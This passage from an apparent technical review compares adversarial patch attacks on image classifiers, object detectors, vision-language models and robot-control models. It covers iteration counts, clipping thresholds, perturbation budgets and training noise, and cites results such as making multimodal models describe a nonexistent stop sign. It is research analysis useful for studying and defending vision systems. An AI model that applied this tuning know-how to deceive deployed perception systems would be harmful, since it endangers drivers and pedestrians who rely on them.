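Some recent papers avoid the problem by counting iterations. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, trains each patch for 3,500 iterations. But even this number doesn't fully describe the training, because the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rises for 100 iterations and then falls along a cosine curve until the end. Testing the patch halfway through is therefore not the same as testing one from a run planned for 1,750 iterations. In the usual form of this schedule, the learning rate in the longer run is still about half its peak at iteration 1,750, while the shorter run would have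 brought it close to zero.

| Attack | Training as reported | What it amounts to | Images per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | 100 epochs | About 66,700 gradient updates | 10,000 |
| Lee and Kolter | 300 steps | 300,000 gradient updates | Many |
| *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* | 3,500 iterations | 3,500 gradient updates | Many |
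| Dutta and Zhang | At most 1,000 iterations | Up to 1,000 gradient updates before a restart | 1 |
| *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* | At most 200 epochs | Up to 200 rounds of an evolutionary search with 30 candidates | 1 scene, in visible and infrared light |
| *ColorFD* | 100 iterations | 100 rounds of an evolutionary search | 1 |

The last column matters as much as the others. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' 100-epoch runs, each photograph contributed to only 100 of the 66,700 updates. Dutta and Zhang's attack, IAP, needed an average of 379 updates in its main test on Swin Transformer Base, but all of them used a single image. So a patch trained on one image for a few hundred updates may fit that image more closely than a universal patch trained for tens of thousands of updates fits any of its training images.

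### Success rises and then levels off

Dutta and Zhang tested seven limits on the number of updates. They attacked Swin Transformer Base with a patch covering 6% of the image instead of their usual 14%. The smaller patch makes the attack harder and leaves more room for improvement.

| Update limit | ASR | Local SSIM | Global SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.0% | 0.870 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.991 |
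| 1,500 | 96.2% | 0.850 | 0.991 |
| 2,000 | 97.3% | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| 2,500 | 98.0% | 0.840 | 0.990 |
| 3,000 | 98.5% | 0.836 | 0.990 |
| 3,500 | 98.6% | 0.834 | 0.990 |

Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 updates added 8.2 percentage points to the success rate, while raising the limit from 3,000 to 3,500 added 0.1. If this test used the same 1,000 images as the main experiments, the last 500 updates made the attack succeed on one more image.

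Other recent attacks follow a similar curve. *InfraQR* (2026) puts patches that resemble QR codes near the edge of infrared images to mislead vision-language models. Its success rate rose from 89.53% at 250 iterations to 97.97% at 1,500, with smaller gains after 1,000 iterations. Raising the learning rate wasn't a good substitute for running more iterations. Rates of 0.01 and 0.03 both worked well, but 0.05 lowered success to 90.88%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also found that more iterations consistently strengthened its patches against the detector YOLOv5.

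Evolutionary searches also level off, though on a different scale. *ColorFD* compared 50, 100 and 150 rounds against two aircraft detectors, YOLOv5u and Faster R-CNN. Success rose substantially between 50 and 100 rounds but only marginally after that. Similarly, raising the setting that controls the number of candidates per round from 2 to 3 helped, but raising it to 5 added little more. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, going from 200 to 300 rounds raised success by about as much as going from 150 to 200, so each extra round added roughly half as much.

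The curves from both evolutionary searches were almost bound to rise. Each search replaces a candidate only with one that scores at least as well, so the best score can't fall, and it measures success on the same images it searches on. IAP's test likewise scores each patch on the image and model used to make it. These tests are a good guide to how long an optimiser needs, but they can't show whether further training makes a pattern worse on new images.

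#### Differences between identical runs

A universal patch does need testing on new images, where its results fluctuate. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch to make the object detector YOLOv3 miss everything in images from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The patch covered 5.78% of each image (100 by 100 pixels out of 416 by 416), and they scored it on 5,000 photographs outside the training set. They repeated the training ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

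Within the last five epochs of a single run, ASR varied by up to 2.15%. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues averaged those five epochs to smooth out the fluctuation, the runs still differed by up to 3.75%. A difference of two or three points between one run of 100 epochs and one run of 200 is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of epochs. Picking the best of the last few epochs by its test score makes the comparison even less reliable, because it counts random fluctuation as success.

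*ColorFD* has the same difficulty with single images. Its results vary from run to run, and some images need several attempts before the attack works well. Several short searches may therefore work better than one long one. If a paper keeps only the best search, its iteration count understates the computation used.

### What extra updates do to similarity

In the IAP test, local SSIM fell from 0.870 to 0.834 and local LPIPS rose from 0.223 to 0.254 as the update limit rose from 500 to 3,500. Both changes indicate less similarity. (Dutta and Zhang's table gives an LPIPS of 0.024 at both 1,000 and 1,500 updates, but the neighbouring values suggest a misprint for about 0.24.) Global SSIM barely changed, as expected for a patch that covers 6% of the image.

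The trade-off between attack success and visual similarity became less favourable as training went on. Between 500 and 1,000 updates, success rose by 8.2 points and local SSIM fell by 0.016. Over the next 2,500 updates, success rose by 4.4 points and local SSIM fell by 0.020.

The losses on some images are probably much larger than these averages. IAP stops at a confidence of 0.9, so an image that reaches it within 500 updates keeps the same patch however high the limit is, and only the more difficult images keep changing. If the whole fall in SSIM came from the 14% of images on which the attack had failed at 500 updates, their local SSIM must have dropped by about 0.26 on average. The real drop is probably smaller, since some successful patches have a confidence below 0.9 and keep changing too. Still, after long training, people are most likely to notice the patches on the difficult images.

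Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, studied the same relationship in a digital attack without a patch. Each update adds a multiple of the gradient to the pixels inside the boxes where the detector currently sees objects. No budget pulls the changes back, so they accumulate. Pham and colleagues measure distortion with

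$$D(x,\hat{x})=1-\frac{\sum_k(x_k-\bar{x})(\hat{x}_k-\bar{\hat{x}})}{\sqrt{\sum_k(x_k-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k(\hat{x}_k-\bar{\hat{x}})^2}}$$

where a bar marks an image's average pixel value. The fraction is the correlation between the two images, so $D$ is 0 when they match perfectly. Because the formula subtracts the averages, it ignores an equal lightening of the whole picture.

Distortion grew with the number of iterations. On the three example images that Pham and colleagues plotted, the detector's loss levelled off within 120 iterations. They recommend that number as a compromise between computation and attack strength, though distortion doesn't stop growing there. An attacker who stops earlier gets a less distorted image but a weaker attack.

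Whether more updates reduce similarity depends on the starting pattern and on any limit on pixel changes. IAP starts from the image's own pixels, so its similarity is perfect at first and can only fall from there. An unrestricted patch that starts from random noise has almost no similarity to begin with, so more updates can hardly reduce it. If a budget limits how much each pixel can change, some pixels soon reach that limit, but later updates can still push more pixels to it.

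The rule for updating pixels can affect visual similarity far more than the number of updates. Dutta and Zhang replaced IAP's update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser, and kept the patch at 14% coverage. Success rose from 99.4% to 100%, but local SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Raising the update limit sevenfold in the earlier test reduced local SSIM by only 0.036. Adam adjusts each colour channel separately and so changes a pixel's hue, which IAP's own rule avoids.

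### Stopping when the attack succeeds

When an attack uses a stopping rule, the designer chooses a limit and a condition for success, and the image and the model determine how many iterations the attack takes. Pham and colleagues found that larger versions of the detector YOLOv8 generally needed more iterations. In one of their photographs, where the objects stood apart, the detector stopped finding any of them after 90 iterations. In another, where one object's box lay inside another's, the same result took about 580. A fixed run of 120 iterations would have changed the first image more than necessary and failed on the second.

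Attacks on the larger models also distorted the images more. For a picture of a bear, $D$ was 0.0004 with the smallest YOLOv8 model and 0.0564 with the largest, about 140 times as much. The model and the stopping rule determine much of an attacked image's similarity score, so a paper that reports the score without naming them is incomplete.

The average number of updates also depends on the limit, because images on which the attack never succeeds run until they reach it. If nine images take 100 updates each and a tenth never succeeds, the average is 190 with a limit of 1,000 and 390 with a limit of 3,000, even though the attack is no slower on the nine images where it works. Restarts can also raise the average. When IAP does not succeed within 1,000 updates, Dutta and Zhang reset the step size and try again up to three times, so a difficult image can take as many as 4,000 updates. Their average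 of 379 includes these further attempts.

The condition for success is also a setting. In Pham and colleagues' photograph with separate objects, after 90 iterations the detector reported no boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50, but it still reported some inaccurate ones when the threshold was 0.25. An attack that stops at the first success may therefore fail against the same model with a lower threshold. IAP's requirement of 0.9 confidence leaves a wider margin than just making "toaster" the most likely class, but it requires more updates and more visible changes.

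Pham and colleagues also offer a rule that stops the attack at a chosen level of distortion, so the result measured is success instead. With distortion set at 10%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models they compared, and allowing more distortion raised success only slowly. For a comparison at equal similarity, stopping at the same distortion is better than stopping after the same number of iterations, provided that the distortion measure matches what people see.

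### Longer training can't supply missing conditions

Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that long training did not make a patch work in new positions if it had stayed in one place during training. They trained patches for 500 epochs, or about 333,000 updates if the batches again held 15 images. A patch kept in the centre of the image during training quickly reached an ASR of 95% when tested there, but moving it by as little as one pixel cut its success to around 18%. A patch placed at random during training reached 72.1%.

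The fixed patch's 95% and the random patch's 72.1% come from different tests. The random patch has to work wherever it lands, not just in one place, so its lower score doesn't make it the weaker patch. For anyone who intends to print a patch and carry it past a camera, the useful comparison is between 72.1% and 18%.

More epochs wouldn't have helped the fixed patch, because they don't change what the optimiser is trying to achieve. For a loss $L$ that is low when the attack works, training in one position $t_0$ looks for

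$$\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(A(\delta,x_i,t_0)\big)$$

where $A$ puts the pattern $\delta$ on image $x_i$, as before. Every gradient comes from position $t_0$. A change to the pattern that helps slightly there and ruins the attack one pixel to the left counts as an improvement, and nothing in later epochs corrects it. Random placement, which is EOT applied to position, also gives the optimiser gradients from the places where the patch would otherwise fail.

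When conditions vary during training, extra epochs can expose the patch to new ones. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels fits into an image of 416 by 416 in 317 × 317, or about 100,000, positions. With one random position per batch, 100 epochs cover at most 66,700 of them, and each further epoch draws 667 more. Giving every image in a batch its own position yields a million draws in the same 100 epochs. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues did this, the average ASR rose from 72.1% to 73.5%. It also rose, from 68.3% to 69.2%, when the patch moved within a window that grew during training. Both gains are smaller than the differences between seeds, so they are suggestive at best, although averages over several runs are steadier than single results.

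Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't isolate the effect of training length. They describe placement runs of 500 epochs and later runs of 100, but report the same 72.1% for random placement in both cases. A 500-epoch run with random placement took 36 hours on their graphics card. A plot of success on new images against epochs, with several seeds, would be needed to show whether the last 400 epochs were worth the time.

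Too few training images can limit a patch in the same way as too few positions. *IPG* (2025), a method for generating many varied patches, reduced its training set from 550 images in steps of 100, and the patches' success fell each time. But extra variety doesn't always help. When the same study added altered copies of the training images, ASR barely changed (59.3% with them and 60.0% without), possibly because the test images didn't vary in the ways the copies did.

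### Telling a plateau from overfitting

Training for more epochs can lead to a plateau, where success stops rising on both the training images and new ones. The designer can then stop to save time, or loosen whatever limit holds the attack back. More epochs can also cause overfitting, where the pattern keeps improving on the training images but gets worse on new ones. The remedy is more varied training or an earlier stop.

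A gap between training and test results doesn't by itself show that longer training did harm. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' fixed patch had a very large gap, but it may have failed at other positions from the first epoch. To show that extra epochs made it worse, they would have had to test it away from the centre at several points during training and find that its success declined.

A pattern can also overfit to a model, and tests on new images won't reveal this if they use the same model. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) gives an example from models that process video and sound. With a basic iterative attack, more iterations made the altered inputs less effective against models the optimiser had not used. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, reduced the problem, but success still fell after enough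 iterations. Varying the inputs during the search also helped, but only partly.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) found that more iterations steadily raised success on the attacked model, but success on other models plateaued. Unusually, its attacks are meant to change an image greatly without changing the classifier's answer. With full access to the model, four versions of the attack succeeded on about 92% to 97% of images after 400 iterations. In the black-box test, success stayed low regardless of the number of iterations.

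Neither of these attacks uses a patch, and a universal patch may transfer better to other models because it has to work on thousands of images. Still, the results are a reason to plot success on a second model alongside success on the first. If the curves diverge after 500 updates, the remaining updates help only an attacker who has the exact model, and in an attack without a perturbation budget they may also make the pattern easier to see.

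## What does a clipping threshold change?

A clipping threshold limits which patterns an optimiser can produce. Loosening it usually raises attack success, with diminishing returns, and lowers similarity to the clean image. The size of these effects depends on whether the threshold applies to the colours a screen can show, each pixel's distance from the clean image, or another quantity, such as the average colour of a patch or the internal code of an image generator.

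### Staying within the displayable range

Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white, but an optimiser can produce values such as 3 or −7. A pattern containing these values can exist only inside the computer. Saving or printing it turns every value above 1 into the same white, so 1.2 and 3.0 become identical and any effect that depended on the difference disappears. Out-of-range values are powerful in a digital test because a typical image model's first layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so a value of 10 contributes ten times as much as white, the highest value a photograph can contain.

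Lee and Kolter measured how an attack performs with and without this advantage. They tested their own patch and DPatch against the detector YOLOv3. DPatch is a 2018 attack on object detectors, and its published version never clipped its colours. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Patch | mAP at confidence threshold 0.001 | mAP at confidence threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
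| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 4.88 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch, clipped | 13.8 | 7.2 |

Lee and Kolter's step size started at 0.1, and their attack with an unclipped patch brought mAP close to zero within 5,000 updates. In that time, a colour value whose gradient kept the same sign could have moved 500 units, on a scale where black and white are one unit apart.

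The gap between the clipped and unclipped results doesn't measure the effect of clipping alone, because the two tests differed in other ways. The unclipped patch always measured 120 by 120 pixels and sat in the top left corner. The clipped patch could appear anywhere in the image, rotated by up to 10 degrees, with its brightness multiplied by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6. It ranged from 80 by 80 to 120 by 120 pixels, so it covered between 3.7% and 8.3% of the image instead of a constant 8.3%. All of these changes make an attack harder. To isolate the effect of clipping, Lee and Kolter would have needed to test a clipped patch in a fixed corner or an unclipped patch under random transformations, and they report neither.

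The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable because both faced the same conditions within each test. Under the easy conditions, DPatch removed 83% of the detector's mAP and Lee and Kolter's patch removed more than 99%. Under the realistic conditions, they removed 29% and 75%. The gap in mAP between the attacks grew from 9 points to 26, so a test with unclipped colours would have greatly understated the difference.

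Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's loss function is the cause. It rewards making the detector detect a single object where the patch is, and once that happens, making it miss everything else improves the loss very little. Lee and Kolter's own loss keeps increasing as the detector misses more objects.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can, so some designers choose a narrower range than 0 to 1. *The Outline of Deception* penalises colours outside the range from 32 to 223 on the 0-to-255 scale, because printers tend to reproduce extreme values inaccurately. The unpenalised range covers about 75% of the full scale.

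### Staying near the clean image

A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ adds a second limit to the displayable range. Together they allow each colour value $x_k$ of the clean image to become any $\hat{x}_k$ with

$$\max(0,\,x_k-\varepsilon)\ \le\ \hat{x}_k\ \le\ \min(1,\,x_k+\varepsilon)$$

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 16/255$ lets each value move by up to 16 steps. Very dark and very bright pixels have less room to change because their values cannot go below 0 or above 255. A value of 5, for example, can rise by 16 but fall by only 5. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore allows a wider range of changes on a grey wall than on a black car.

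*PhysPatch* directly tests the effect of the budget, using five budgets, four models from 2024 and 2025, and 100 random driving scenes. The attack is meant to make a multimodal model describe a nonexistent stop sign when asked what is most likely to influence the car's next decision. It succeeds if GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rates the answer's similarity to the target description at 0.5 or higher.

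| Budget (steps out of 255) | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 4% | 10% | 13.0% | 2.19 |
| 8 | 36% | 31% | 11% | 22% | 25.0% | 3.05 |
| 16 | 42% | 36% | 14% | 26% | 29.5% | 3.72 |
| 32 | 44% | 39% | 16% | 29% | 32.0% | 4.96 |
| 64 | 48% | 41% | 17% | 31% | 34.3% | 5.63 |

(The averages are calculated from the four columns before them.)

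Doubling the clipping threshold from 4 to 8 nearly doubled average success. Doubling it again to 16 added 4.5 percentage points, and the next two doublings added less than 3 points each. FID, the distance between the attacked images and the clean ones as a group, rose with every increase. *PhysPatch* chooses 16 as a compromise between success and image quality. The figures partly support that choice, since going from 16 to 32 added about 2 points of success per unit of FID, compared with nearly 7 from 8 to 16. But there's also a good case for 8, which kept 85% of the success achieved at 16 with an FID 18% lower.

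The differences at the top of the table are small for a test of 100 images, where one point is one image. *PhysPatch* also reports three repeated runs at the default budget of 16, again on 100 random images. Success against GPT-4o averaged 39.7% in these runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 36% in the budget test. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the gain from raising the budget to 32. The upward trend is probably real, because success rose at every step on all four models. However, the models were all tested on the same altered images, so their results aren't independent.

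#### Why the gains shrink

For very small changes, success should depend strongly on the budget. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the attack's objective for colour value $k$, a small change $\delta$ improves that objective by about $\sum_k g_k\delta_k$. The best choice within the budget moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction, which gives

$$\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_k g_k\delta_k=\varepsilon\sum_k|g_k|$$

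Doubling $\varepsilon$ therefore doubles the improvement, as long as the changes stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

Success is a yes-or-no outcome, though, so a larger budget can only add successes among the images that haven't yet fooled the model, and those are the difficult ones. There is probably another reason in *PhysPatch*, which optimises the patch on three versions of the image-text model CLIP and then tests it on models whose gradients it never uses. A larger budget lets the patch match its target more closely on CLIP, but the extra changes may not affect the other models.

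#### Equal budgets, unequal images

The budget limits how much each pixel can change, but it doesn't determine how the result looks. In its main comparison, *PhysPatch* gave several other attacks the same budget of 16 as its own, on patches covering about 1% of the image. SSA-CWA had an FID of 8.60, compared with 3.59 for *PhysPatch*. Even with a budget of 64, *PhysPatch* had an FID of 5.63, so by this measure it disturbed the images less than SSA-CWA did with a quarter of the budget. However, the test of different budgets used fewer images, and FID estimates from 100 images are rough. FID also describes whole images, so it doesn't measure how obvious the patch looks up close.

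Dutta and Zhang also object to budgets, because a uniform limit ignores how visible a change is in each part of the image. They argue that targeted attacks need unbounded changes, and that the designer should put the changes where people are least likely to notice them. But in their own comparison, the attack with a budget of 16/255 nearly always succeeded against ResNet-50, so unbounded changes were not essential for every model.

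A budget must also be measured from a clean image. *PhysPatch* has one because it makes a separate patch for each scene, starting from the pixels already there. A universal patch has no single background, so its designer has to set the limit around a chosen picture or restrict something other than the distance from the scene.

### Limits on colour and brightness

*The Outline of Deception* describes an attack that puts a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, where it doesn't cover the number or symbol. A neural network generates the ring's pattern. One part of its loss function compares the average colour of the ring with the average colour of the clean image in the same area, using the colour distance ΔE:

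$$L_{\text{colour}}=\max(0,\ \Delta E-12)$$

A colour difference (ΔE) of up to 12 adds nothing to the loss, and anything above 12 increases it. The paper bases this threshold on a scale in which a ΔE between 2 and 10 is a slight difference and one between 10 and 49 is clearly noticeable, so the threshold permits differences that people can easily see. The paper's stated reason is that a stricter limit would lower attack success and a looser one would make people more likely to spot the ring. That is plausible, but the paper reports tests of different ring widths and none of different colour limits, so it isn't known how much the limit lowers attack success.

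Because the formula uses averages, it can give a low ΔE for an obvious pattern, such as a ring of alternating black and white segments on a mid-grey background. In the CIELAB system, black has a lightness of 0 and white has 100, so the ring's average is 50. If the background also has a lightness of 50, ΔE is 0, although every pixel of the ring differs in lightness by 50 from the background it covers. The attack's other penalties, for extreme colours, strong saturation and unsuitable texture, discourage such a ring.

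The texture penalties depend on the colour limit, however. The attack multiplies them by

$$g(\Delta E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(12-\Delta E)}}$$

so that the optimiser first gets the colour roughly right and then works on the texture. At a ΔE of 11 this factor is 0.98, and at 13 it is only 0.02. The colour penalty at 13 is also tiny, at 0.1 after weighting. If the program lets gradients pass through the factor, the optimiser could therefore reduce its total loss by making the colour match slightly worse, which would switch off most of the texture penalties.

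Images attacked with the colour-limited ring had an average SSIM of 0.929, lower than the 0.959 for an unrestricted patch based on Brown and colleagues' method. The ring's lower score may reflect its size, since it covered up to about 10% of the image and the patch covered only 3.5%. The scores therefore don't show how well the colour limit works.

#### A narrow range of brightness

*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* describes a universal patch with a brightness limit that doesn't depend on the background. Its loss function includes a term that compares the patch with a plain white one, and the weight of that term affects how much of the brightness scale the patch uses. An ordinary patch has a range of 1, so a range of 0.35 is a 65% reduction. The results below are from 2023, for a 70 by 70 pixel patch tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, which is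 now an old design.

| Brightness range | Success | After slight blurring | After random colour drift of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 89.4% | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 22.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 10.1% | 27.3% |

Restricting the patch's brightness range made it more fragile, even at a 65% reduction, which appears harmless in the first column of results. After blurring, the unrestricted patch kept 53% of its success, the patch with a range of 0.35 kept 25%, and the one with a range of 0.24 kept 14%. The pattern was the same under random colour drift, which imitates a printer's errors. The paper nevertheless concludes that the patch can lose 65% of its range without losing success, and describes patches as highly redundant in brightness.

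This is probably because a patch with less contrast can lose less of it before the model stops responding to the patch. A digital test on undisturbed images can't detect this smaller margin, so someone who chose the tightest limit with no apparent drop in success would end up with a patch that is much less likely to work when a camera is slightly out of focus.

Making the whole patch lighter or darker, by adding the same amount to all its colour values, changed success by less than two points at each of the three brightness ranges. This suggests that the patch depends more on contrast between neighbouring pixels than on its overall shade. If the same is true of other attacks, a limit on average colour, like the one for traffic signs, may reduce success less than a limit on contrast would.

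### Limits inside an image generator

Some attacks change pixels only indirectly. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) designed T-shirt patches that look like ordinary pictures but stop detectors from finding the wearer. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise from a compressed grid of numbers called a latent code. Each position in the grid corresponds to an 8-by-8-pixel area.

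The attack starts with a reference picture and works out its code halfway through the generator's usual 50 steps. It then changes the code to fool the detector, clipping each number to within 0.5 of its original value. The generator's remaining 25 steps turn the altered code into a picture. The threshold strictly limits changes to the code, but the generator may turn a small change in the code into a large change in the picture.

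Wang and colleagues chose a clipping threshold of 0.5 after comparing attack success and similarity at several thresholds. To measure similarity, they had GPT-4o describe the reference picture and used CLIP to compare the patch with that description. A patch showing a dog could therefore score well even if its fur and pose differed from the reference and hardly any pixels matched. This measure suits a T-shirt because passers-by don't know what the original design looked like.

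With a clipping threshold of zero, the patch would be roughly the reference picture, which had a success rate of 36.9% against the detector YOLOv4-tiny. A threshold of 0.5 raised the rate to 75.5%. Even a plain grey patch had a success rate of 30.0%, because any patch hides part of the person.

Wang and colleagues then used the finished patch as the reference picture for a second round, with a new limit of 0.5 around its code. On four detectors, the second round raised success by 1.2 to 4.3 percentage points and lowered similarity by 5.0 to 13.2 points. The paper's main results use patches that went through both rounds. The 0.5 limits how far the code can move in one round, so the final patch can be further from the original picture than that limit suggests. The same would happen with a pixel budget if a designer repeatedly treated the latest attacked image as the clean one.

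### Hard limits and penalties

The traffic-sign limit of 12 and the latent limit of 0.5 both look like thresholds, but they work differently. Let $L(\delta)$ be a loss that is low when the attack works and $D(\delta)$ a measure of visible change. A designer can then choose between three kinds of problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hard limit:}\quad & \min_\delta\ L(\delta)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ D(\delta)\le\tau\\
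\text{penalty:}\quad & \min_\delta\ L(\delta)+\lambda D(\delta)\\
\text{penalty above a threshold:}\quad & \min_\delta\ L(\delta)+\lambda\max(0,\,D(\delta)-\tau)
\end{aligned}$$

A hard limit guarantees that no result exceeds $\tau$, whereas a penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of change and allows any change that lowers the attack's own loss by more than the penalty. *The Outline of Deception* adds 0.10 for each unit of ΔE above 12, so a ring with a ΔE of 20 adds 0.8 to the loss. The attack's own loss is the classifier's raw score for the correct sign. If the stronger colour lowers that score by more than 0.8, the total loss still falls, and the ring keeps its ΔE of 20.

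*The Outline of Deception* uses penalties because hard clipping can stall optimisation at the limit. Whether it does depends on where the clipping happens. If clipping is part of the calculation from the pattern to the loss, changing a value beyond the limit has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and cannot move it back. This is a risk when a neural network generates the patch and the program clips the network's output. Lee and Kolter's attack instead clips the pattern after each update, so a value that passes the limit is reset to exactly the limit, where it still affects the loss and can move back once its gradient changes direction.

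The shape of a penalty matters too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, clip colours to the range from 0 to 1 and discourage large changes with a term based on the L2 norm. Their attack maximises

$$J=J_{\text{error}}+\beta\,\frac{1}{\|\delta\odot\tilde{M}\|_2}$$

where $J_{\text{error}}$ measures how wrong the classifier is, $\beta$ is 1, and the mask $\tilde{M}$ gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. They avoid the L∞ norm because it depends only on the single largest change, so the optimiser can jump back and forth between two poor solutions.

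The fraction gets larger as the change gets smaller. It falls by 5 when the norm grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 0.05 when the norm grows from 10 to 20. The term therefore strongly penalizes the first small changes and hardly penalizes increasing a change that is already large, which is roughly the opposite of what a threshold does. The term alone also sets no maximum on the size of the change.

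#### When a stronger penalty backfires

Since a penalty makes visible changes more expensive, raising its weight ought to keep the attacked image closer to the clean one. Dutta and Zhang's attack, IAP, has a penalty of this kind with an adjustable weight $w_3$:

$$L=w_1L_{\text{target}}-w_2L_{\text{true}}+w_3D(x,\hat{x})$$

The first two terms push the classifier towards the target class and away from the correct one. The third is IAP's texture-weighted distance from the clean image. When Dutta and Zhang increased this term's weight, similarity improved at first but got worse once the term began to dominate the loss.

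IAP's stopping rule may explain this. If the penalty keeps undoing progress towards the required confidence, the attack needs more updates, which tend to lower similarity. The penalty can also overshoot, because it pushes each altered pixel towards its clean value equally hard however close the pixel is, so an update can carry the pixel past that value. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that the largest penalty weight will produce the least visible patch, so the weight needs testing at several values.

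Weights are also harder to transfer from one attack to another than hard limits. The weight of 0.10 in the traffic-sign attack is relative to the classifier's raw scores, which can differ in scale between classifiers. If another classifier's scores were ten times as large, the same weight would restrain the attack only a tenth as much.

### Why thresholds on different scales can't be compared

The limits in these papers range from 0.35 to 16, but their order says nothing about which is strictest.

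| Limit | What the number measures | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest change to any colour value, in steps of 1/255 | Hard limit |
| 12 | ΔE between the average colours of the patch and the clean image | Penalty above the threshold |
| 0.75 | Distance from mid-grey, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Penalty above the threshold |
| 0.5 | Largest change to any number in a latent code, per round | Hard limit |
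| 0.35 | Share of the brightness scale that the patch uses | Result of a penalty |

Most of these scales have no fixed conversion between them. For example, keeping to the budget of 16/255 doesn't guarantee keeping to the colour limit of 12, or vice versa. A 16-step change to mid-grey can have a ΔE of about 6 or about 16, depending on which channels change, so it may fall within the colour limit or exceed it. The black and white ring keeps to the colour limit because its average colour matches perfectly, but its pixels change by far more than 16 steps.

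Even two limits of the same kind can be compared only if they use the same units. *The Outline of Deception* compares its attack with a bounded attack with a budget of 0.1. That budget allows a change of up to 25.5 steps out of 255 if colours range from 0 to 1, but only 12.75 if they range from −1 to 1, the scale the paper uses for its own patch.

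## What does the noise level change?

Noise can enter an attack through its starting pattern, its training or the way it alters an image, and researchers also use random patches as controls. There is little evidence on most of these uses. The type of starting noise makes no clear difference to success, and no published test appears to vary training noise alone. The most direct comparison of noise levels comes from a digital attack, and its figures look inconsistent.

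### The starting pattern

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared five starting patterns for their universal patch: black, white, grey, uniform noise and normally distributed noise, N(0.5, 0.5). None had a clear advantage in ASR. Patches that started from normally distributed noise converged faster, so the researchers used it in their other experiments. Changing only the random seed could shift their results by up to 3.75%, so this comparison could only have revealed a fairly large effect.

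Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain the faster convergence, but it may have to do with contrast. If the second 0.5 in N(0.5, 0.5) is a standard deviation, about 32% of the starting values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 (more if it is a variance). After clipping, the pattern has a standard deviation of about 0.36, compared with 0.29 for uniform noise over the full range. Testing this explanation would require starting from normal noise with several different spreads, and they used only one.

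*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also reports similar results across four random seeds, although a seed usually affects more than the starting pattern. Recent papers still use both kinds of start. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, starts with plain grey, while *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) considers both plain grey and Gaussian noise.

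### Random noise during training

As part of EOT, many designers add fresh random values at each update to imitate a camera's sensor noise and the small irregularities of a print. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* does this with a formula that, in the notation used here, is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{train}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\alpha\,T(\hat{x})+\eta\big),\qquad \eta_k\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

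Here $T$ rotates, rescales or distorts the attacked image $\hat{x}$, $\alpha$ changes its brightness, and $\eta$ adds a separate random number to each colour value. The noise level is $\sigma$.

For small $\sigma$, it's possible to work out what the noise does to the search. If $L$ is a loss that is low when the attack works, its average over the noise is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat{x}+\eta)\big]\approx L(\hat{x})+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \hat{x}_k^2}$$

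The second term is large when the loss rises steeply on both sides of the current pattern, so that small pixel errors make the attack fail. Training with noise therefore favours patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the weight of this term, so training favours tolerance of errors more strongly, even if this means some loss of success on undisturbed images. A very high $\sigma$ would also obscure the pattern and make the gradients less reliable.

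Independent noise imitates some physical errors poorly. A printer that turns every bright red slightly brown makes the same error across the whole patch, whereas independent errors largely cancel when many pixels are averaged. Where the noise is added also matters. The formula above adds it to the whole image, much as a camera does. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* adds uniform noise to the patch alone, along with random changes of contrast and brightness, which imitates printing errors more closely.

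#### One value, rarely varied

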